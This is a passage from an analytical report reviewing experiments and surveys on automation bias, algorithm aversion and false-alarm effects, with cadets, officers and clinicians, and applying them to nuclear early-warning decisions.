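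This result is encouraging, because it is easier to get people to look at evidence than to change how they weigh it. But the students were making imaginary choices on paper and had been told exactly how reliable each source was. A real military system, backed by official procedure, might carry more authority than an imaginary flight computer. The test also does not distinguish between the remaining explanations, because saving effort, a loud display and shared responsibility would all lead people to look at the gauges less.

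Skitka also tested shared responsibility by adding a second person. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many omission errors and about as many commission errors as the students who worked alone. Across all the students, omission errors averaged 1.85 and commission errors 3.25, out of a possible six of each.

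This result is worrying because the American warning system depends heavily on having several people evaluate an alarm. The two students in each pair shared a screen and an aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The experiment suggests that a second officer reading the same computer output adds little protection. The four American command posts of 1980 each received some sensor data directly, and the experiment did not test what happens when the second officer has a separate source of data.

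### The pull towards doing something

Some apparent deference to a machine may be a preference for action. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for a response, while the gauges generally called for no response or a different one. Skitka therefore varied which source called for action. In one scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where only the computer or only the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating. They tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when they read that overheating could release radioactivity and harm people nearby.

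Skitka described this as an action bias that led people to follow the less reliable source. But following that source can be reasonable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the chance of overheating was 50% before any readings, the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, and their errors are independent. If only the computer indicates overheating, the chance that it is right is about 31%. Shutting down is then justified if missing a real fault would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown.

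Shutting down a reactor is cautious and reversible, as is sending bomber crews to their aircraft. Launching missiles is irreversible, so the students' behaviour does not show that leaders would lean towards launching. But it does suggest that people judge conflicting evidence partly by what they fear. Officers who mainly fear missing an attack may give more weight to the one sensor that indicates one.

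### Reliable aids and advice that is hard to check

Later reviews also found automation bias outside aviation. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, focusing on software that advises doctors and nurses. Goddard's thesis, which contains a version of the review, pools the four most comparable medical experiments. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms with or without a computer's reading, and in the fourth, nurses checked drug orders. When the computer was wrong, participants made the corresponding error in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for those without the computer's output. Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by about 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

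This effect is much smaller than the one in the flight simulator. Doctors often misread electrocardiograms even without computer advice, so most of their agreement with the computer's mistakes was not caused by the computer. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can therefore greatly exaggerate automation bias when the task is difficult.

A stricter measure counts only cases in which people changed a right answer to a wrong one. In four studies that Goddard describes, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The software also helped people correct mistakes. In one study, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used it, even though they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

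Goddard found that people monitor an alarm system less carefully, and so miss more of its failures, when it is highly but not perfectly reliable. A less reliable aid can keep people more alert, but one study found that below about 70% reliability, performance suffered or people stopped using the aid. People also watched more carefully when an aid's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. These findings give some experimental support to Podvig's conjecture that operators are less likely to question a dependable warning system.

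People also seem more prone to follow wrong advice when it is hard to check. Researchers had generally believed that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and also found it among people doing a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem, and the advice was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the cause is cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision takes.

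In one study Goddard describes, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images made false marks so unlike human mistakes that observers easily dismissed them. The evidence on how task complexity affects automation bias is still mixed. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both omission and commission errors among people using prescribing software, but making the task more complex or interrupting it did not affect the bias. Lyell and Coiera warn that few of the studies they reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

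If Lyell and Coiera's explanation is right, the way a warning system presents its data affects how often officers will accept its errors. An officer who can see satellite and radar reports side by side can check a warning more easily than one who receives the single fused verdict that Richter and Tom describe. Lyell and Coiera's review included only studies in which participants could verify the advice and do the task without the computer, so it has no results on advice that people cannot check. A watch team on Blair's timeline has to give its first verdict before the radars can detect anything, so it cannot use radar to check the warning.

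### Radiologists and language models

The early experiments used simple alarms and rule-based programs, whose error rates are not relevant to current software. Those experiments leave open whether people still follow wrong advice when it comes from modern AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

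| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI. That belief is what matters for automation bias, and the radiologists could examine every image for themselves.

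Experience only partly protected the radiologists from following wrong advice. Watch officers cannot gain the kind of experience that a senior radiologist gets from seeing thousands of real cancers, because no officer has seen a real attack.

The effect also appears with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that language models make the problem worse, because they express wrong answers as fluently as right ones, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The trial with physicians does not show whether the bias is stronger with a language model than with an older kind of aid.

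### From the laboratory to the warning room

Skitka's students took part for course credit, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals doing a familiar job, but they knew they were in a simulator. Officers who believed that a nuclear war might be starting would have more reason to check carefully. High stakes also bring fear and time pressure, however, and Goddard's review found that time pressure and workload can increase reliance on a machine. These experiments cannot establish whether the added care or the added pressure would have the stronger effect.

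The sessions were also short, and the aids failed far more often than a working warning system could. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events in about an hour, and Dratsch's suggestions were wrong on 12 of 50 mammograms, so participants had repeated chances to discover that the advice was unreliable. A watch officer may serve for months without seeing a serious failure. If reliable aids do make people less careful, the laboratory figures could understate how often an officer would miss a failure.

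In the simulator, 88 of the aid's 94 instructions were correct, so a student who followed one without checking would usually be right. Warning crews have had the opposite experience, because every alarm of a nuclear attack has been false. That gives them a strong reason to doubt the next one, and may make them less likely than the students to commit a commission error. But an empty screen has been correct on every day of their careers, so the students' omission errors may be more relevant to warning crews than their commission errors.

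## Laboratory experiments on rejecting good automated advice

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasting, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and found that simple formulas did better than human experts. The experts were sceptical, and stories about their resistance circulated for decades, but few researchers ran experiments on when or why people reject a better algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one explanation, that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

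### Seeing the algorithm fail

In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw the application data of real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model forecast the same ranks from the same data.

One group made practice forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result after each one. A second group saw only the model's forecasts and the results, a third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

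The model was not very accurate, but it was more accurate than the people. In the practice round it was off by about 23 percentiles on average, and people were off by about 27. In two other experiments, where people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, the model was off by about four ranks and people by more than eight. The model was the better choice for every group in all five experiments.

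A reanalysis of the data, *Reproducing the original findings*, gives the choices made in the largest experiment, which used the airline task.

| What people saw before choosing | Number of people | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts and errors | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts and errors | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, while seeing their own errors made no significant difference. Avoiding the model was more understandable among people who saw only its errors, since they could not know that their own would be larger. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of errors saw the model do better than the person, and even those people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically significant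 in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

A watch officer is more like the participants who saw only the model's errors, because the military records its computers' false alarms but has no record of the mistakes people would have made doing the same job without computers.

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put people off an adviser more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot, whether the adviser was a predictive model or a large language model. One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found there too.

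They also found that people avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be an ordinary reaction to a blatant mistake by any adviser. Reporting a mass missile attack on a quiet day is about as blatant a mistake as a warning system can make, and crews might remember it even if the system had correctly reported hundreds of test launches.

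In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithmic advice because they believed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Telling people about an algorithm's ability to learn made them more willing to use it. The belief is often false for machine learning but roughly true of rule-based programs, which repeat an error until an engineer changes the rule. It is therefore sensible for an officer to distrust such a program until someone has repaired it.

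### Letting people adjust the output

People will often accept an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose the model's.

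The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a later experiment with the same task, 47% of people chose the model when they could not adjust it, 71% when they could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by up to two. Those allowed ten percentiles moved the forecasts by only five on average.

But control over the output did not always improve accuracy. In the airline task, some participants could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount. They were much more willing to use the model than participants who could not change its forecasts, but their final forecasts were no more accurate, partly because some of them made large changes that reduced accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so the desire for control is not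 specific to machines.

A forecast on a 100-point scale is easier to adjust slightly than a missile warning. In Blair's timeline, the watch team reports no, medium or high confidence, and lowering medium to no confidence stops the calls to the president. A system that gave officers a probability to revise would be closer to the experiment, although they would have only minutes to do so.

Other measures against aversion have had modest effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 32 experimental studies, found that interventions significantly reduced algorithm aversion, with a fairly small overall effect size of 0.23.

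### People who prefer algorithms

Other experiments found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise the estimate. They then calculated how far people had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

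Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. In one experiment, everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was an average of many people's estimates.

| What people estimated | Weight on advice labelled as an algorithm's | Weight on the same advice labelled as people's |
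|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Songs' positions in the coming week's chart | 37% | 21% |
| How much one stranger would like another | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the third task to 119 researchers, who on average wrongly predicted that people would give an algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the single person's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's nearly 100%. They gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%. Participants were not showing automation bias, because they gave the algorithm more weight than the person but still much less than they should have.

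Logg and colleagues also tested 70 American national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors. The professionals estimated a man's weight and forecast electric car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and the timing of Brexit. They gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public, who gave it more weight.

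The professionals would have been right to ignore one piece of advice, which gave only a 12% chance of sanctions that were later imposed. But across all three forecasts, keeping to their initial estimates made them less accurate. They discounted human advice too, so this was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Still, a commander who ignores a good warning system out of general self-confidence trusts it too little, just as one who dislikes computers does.

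### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ mainly in whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Logg's participants knew nothing about its past performance. Dietvorst's control groups had not seen the model perform either, and they preferred it or were roughly evenly split. Both sets of experiments are consistent with people starting out willing to use an algorithm and losing confidence when it errs. Horowitz's three-stage model describes the same sequence, but over the life of a technology, whereas the experiments cover less than an hour.

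People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing participants any past results. 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites similar evidence that high self-confidence can lead people to reject automated advice unfairly, while low self-confidence can make them more willing to rely on it. Experienced officers might therefore resist a program that does their own job more than one that replaces a report from another command post.

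The type of task also matters, but researchers disagree about how. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, which found that people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. But Logg's participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction.

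*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes a rule that accounts for more of the results. People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision does not need to be tailored to an individual, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they prefer humans, by an average of 0.50. If the rule carries over to nuclear warning, officers are likely to be fairly willing to let a machine detect rocket plumes, which no person can do as well, but less willing to accept its advice on what a particular adversary intends, because they may doubt that it is better than a person at that.

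Uncertainty may also push people towards human judgment. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people tolerated erratic forecasters for a better chance of a nearly perfect forecast. People care most about the first unit of error and progressively less about each further one, so a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes badly wrong can seem more attractive than one who is always slightly wrong. Human forecasts vary more than a model's, so people may prefer them. This is a bad preference for nuclear warning, where a single large error could be fatal.

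The experiments provide the least evidence about high-stakes decisions. Dietvorst's participants could earn a bonus of at most ten dollars. Horowitz and Kahn summarise research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, and surveys have found that ground controllers similarly preferred crewed aircraft to drones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that ethical concerns strengthen aversion when automated advice influences high-risk decisions. If higher stakes do increase aversion, the people at the top of the warning chain may be more inclined to reject a machine's advice than the students in the experiments were.

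Recent work gives little support to the idea that people have a fixed dislike of algorithms. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. It concludes that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no sign that they favoured answers from humans. Most participants in this research are consumers or online volunteers, so their average behaviour is a poor guide to how a particular watch team would behave.

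### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Most of the system failures that warning crews see are false alarms. Repeated false alarms can make people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Part of this reaction is well calibrated when real threats are rare. But people can also discount alarms more than the system's record justifies, or use that record poorly.

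Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

Matching is inefficient, though it seems reasonable. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, nobody can tell which, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, but matching, by responding to a random 75% of them, is right only 62.5% of the time. If only 25% of alarms are true, matching means ignoring about three-quarters of the real emergencies, which would be disastrous if a missed emergency were much worse than an unnecessary response.

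The cry-wolf effect also appears outside the laboratory. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital, where 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms the nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to a new one. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado warnings across the United States. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected in areas where the proportion of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. These areas may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what the effect would produce.

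Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision, of which 45% were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

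The controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays, so they did not depend on the alert to detect a conflict. This probably protected them, which suggests that false alarms do less harm when people have another source of information. A missile warning officer has no such source until the radars can detect the missiles.

Formal procedure may also help keep officers responding to alarms. American command posts kept holding routine conferences over indications that nearly always turned out to be no threat. The cry-wolf effect could still influence what officers said in those conferences, for example by making them quicker to blame the software. None of these experiments tested people whose rules required them to respond to every alarm.

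False alarms and missed events affect different behaviour. A good alarm system lets people respond quickly when it sounds and attend to other work while it is silent. False alarms would likely slow their response, while misses would likely make them less willing to turn to other work, because people who know the system misses events keep checking the raw data themselves.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. As expected, misses by the aid reduced only the students' willingness to rely on it when it was silent. False alarms also reduced that willingness, but they made the students worse at responding to alerts as well, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did.

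A warning system with a low alarm threshold may lead its crew to miss real attacks, because people who hear more false alarms may respond to fewer of the true ones. In a hypothetical example, a sensitive system detects 99% of attacks and its crew takes 90% of the true alarms seriously, so together they catch about 89% of attacks. A less sensitive system detects 95%, but its crew takes 98% of the true alarms seriously, so together they catch about 93%. A designer who counted only the sensors' misses would choose the first system, even though it catches fewer attacks once the crew is included. Nobody has measured how much a nuclear crew's response would change with more false alarms.

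A crew that stops assuming all is well when no alarm sounds is less likely to commit the omission errors that were so common in the flight simulator. But checking data that turn out to contain nothing takes time and attention, and may slow the crew's other work.

### The rising cost of rejecting AI forecasts

The harm from a trust gap depends on how good the rejected advice is. In geopolitical forecasting, automated advice has improved quickly. Ben Wilson (2026) compared professional forecasters with AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, written for the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

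An official who ignored AI forecasts in early 2025 lost little if skilled human forecasters were available. By the summer of 2026, the same official would have been ignoring forecasts about as good as those of professional forecasters. If the security professionals in Logg's experiment are typical, many officials would ignore such forecasts, and few of them forecast as well as the people on Metaculus's team.

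People who are given the forecasts may not use them well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies in which people worked with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. People rejecting good advice could have caused this, but the average does not separate that from other causes.

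The tie provides little evidence about forecasting nuclear attack. Forecasting contests use many questions that resolve within months, so the scores can show who is good at them. Suppose one forecaster puts the daily chance of a nuclear attack at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten thousand. As long as no attack comes, their scores will be almost identical, even after years of daily forecasts. Yet in the earlier example of a lone satellite alarm, using the higher figure instead of the lower one raises the probability that the alarm is real from 0.1% to 9%.

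## Experiments and surveys with soldiers, cadets and military tasks

Few experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion have used military tasks, and fewer still have used soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn based one on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, a job that junior military staff might do with a computer's help. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

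### Friend or enemy

Participants learned to tell the two kinds of aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still going on. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

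The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be. With only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing. The participants had no way of knowing this, and they did little better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

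People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice disagrees with a first answer about half the time, so if people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

Participants did not consistently prefer human or AI advisers. They changed their answers more often for a human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for an AI when it was described as still in testing. Confidence in their own ability made a clearer difference. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Those with perfect scores also paid more attention to the description of the AI, changing their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing.

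### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, while those who know a little would rely on it too much, because beginners tend to overestimate how much they understand (a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect). People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as its performance justifies. Unlike Horowitz's three-stage model, which is based on the age of a technology, this prediction is based on a person's knowledge and begins with aversion.

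The researchers measured people's familiarity with AI, their knowledge of it (with two quiz questions), and their experience using it or programming. They then estimated how often people at each level would change an answer after advice from an AI.

| Measure of background in AI | Answers changed at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
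| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The figures rise and fall as predicted, but they measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was a mistake. A rate of 25% therefore does not necessarily indicate bias. The 16% rate among people with the strongest background in AI could equally mean that they were well calibrated or that they were the most averse to AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so very few had top scores for knowledge.

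Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence for calibration in a smaller analysis of whether the changes helped. A change made on an algorithm's advice could either correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the changes by those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the changes by those with a lot. Guessing and then switching blindly would also produce about half, so the people with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. They may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

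### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later repeated the same experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. It set out two competing predictions. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might rely too heavily on a machine, or their training might make them more careful with it. In May 2025 the researchers emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

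They analysed only the five easier rounds, in which the picture always showed enough to work out the right answer.

| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
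| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals in the table are too large for that. Each person had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, which comes to 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the table's totals.

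The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, and people could follow wrong advice only in those rounds. Dividing the errors by half the rounds gives an error rate of 7.8% for the cadets and 18.0% for the public, about twice the rate across all rounds. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, and it gives nearly the same result. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

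The figures for algorithm aversion are less informative. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so the highest possible score was about 50%. Any unchanged answer counted as a rejection, so a cadet who classified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would get the maximum score without rejecting any correct advice.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose first answers were right as often as in practice, which was 77% of the time for the cadets and 52% for the public. Correct advice would then have contradicted about 59 of the cadets' first answers and about 382 of the public's. The cadets accepted it in about 29 of those cases and the public in about 78. On these assumptions, the cadets rejected about half of the useful corrections and the public rejected about 80%. People probably did not do exactly as well under time pressure as in practice, and a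 few rounds either way would change the cadets' figure a lot. Still, the two groups could easily have differed widely in how often they rejected useful corrections, despite the nearly identical 44.4% and 45.1%.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, but the data are too weak to support this. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

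The figures for how often people changed their answers are also inconsistent. The summary tables give 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, with no explanation for the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The text reports that cadets did so 8.5% of the time with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, and that whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

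Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had read about the adviser. But the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the experiment could not show whether cadets can judge a system's accuracy for themselves.

### Why the cadets did better

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to the academy's teaching about AI. But the experiment did not test any training, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were Americans, while the public came from nine countries. More of the cadets were male (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and more had studied science or engineering. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue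 that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But three years of using chatbots and seeing them make mistakes could have affected how readily people accepted advice from an AI.

The cadets were also much better at the task, and people who know the answer need advice less. A large gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. In the same model, background in AI did not significantly predict errors. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. Even so, the result does not directly support the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

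The cadets' attitudes fit the idea of informed caution better. They were more excited about AI than the public and less likely to find it sinister, but more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Approving a strike

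In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system that the Israeli military uses to recommend targets, and gave military personnel a hypothetical decision about killing people. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

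*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that people will approve an AI's recommendations without scrutiny.

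The comparison shows that people relied on the AI less than on human officers. This is a trust gap only if the AI was at least as accurate as the officers. People could also have relied on both too much. The participants also knew that researchers were studying them. A commenter at Schneier on Security pointed out that the paper mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a careful operator who followed the rules could still approve many wrong targets.

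The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments that recorded people's choices about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people may ignore an AI tool's data altogether, although researchers usually assume that they will give it at least some consideration.

### What senior officers say they trust

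*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55. The American military chooses its generals and admirals from this group, while cadets are decades away from senior command.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once to measure how much each one matters. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. Each officer rated nine scenarios from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

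| Feature of the technology | Average trust at one level | Average trust at another level |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (moderate) | 0.70 (maximum) |
| Human control | 0.59 (fully autonomous) | 0.68 (control shared with humans) |
| Civilian deaths | 0.47 (most deaths) | Higher at every lower level |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Trust fell by 0.31 when deaths went from the fewest to the most, but rose by only 0.11 when precision went from moderate to maximum. Officers trusted the technology more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when international rules governed it than when no rules did. Their trust depended little on which other countries had adopted the technology, even if those countries were China or Russia.

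Some of these preferences are hard to classify as good or bad calibration. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it should perform reliably, but the officers were rating technologies whose results they already knew. A low score after 2,000 civilian deaths may express disapproval of the outcome more than doubt about the machine. The officers' comments are more informative than their scores. One wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems without an accountable human, a standard that a good system could meet. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this means that no improvement in performance would earn that officer's full trust.

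Officers' statements about trust may not predict what they do. Lushenko warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve the use of technologies they do not trust. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

The study's conclusions about strategic decisions are also an extrapolation. Its scenarios described battlefield technology on the ground, in the air or in space, and none had software advising a leader on whether to go to war. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

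### Ground controllers and drones

An earlier dispute over drones shows how survey answers and behaviour can differ. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a survey of about 450 American controllers and observers, who help direct air strikes from the ground. The paper distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. When enemies were close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90% of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board.

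People who had directed armed drones in combat were not significantly more likely to prefer them, and neither were those who had used drones for an above-average share of their missions. Those who had more contact with drone crews were somewhat more favourable towards drones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

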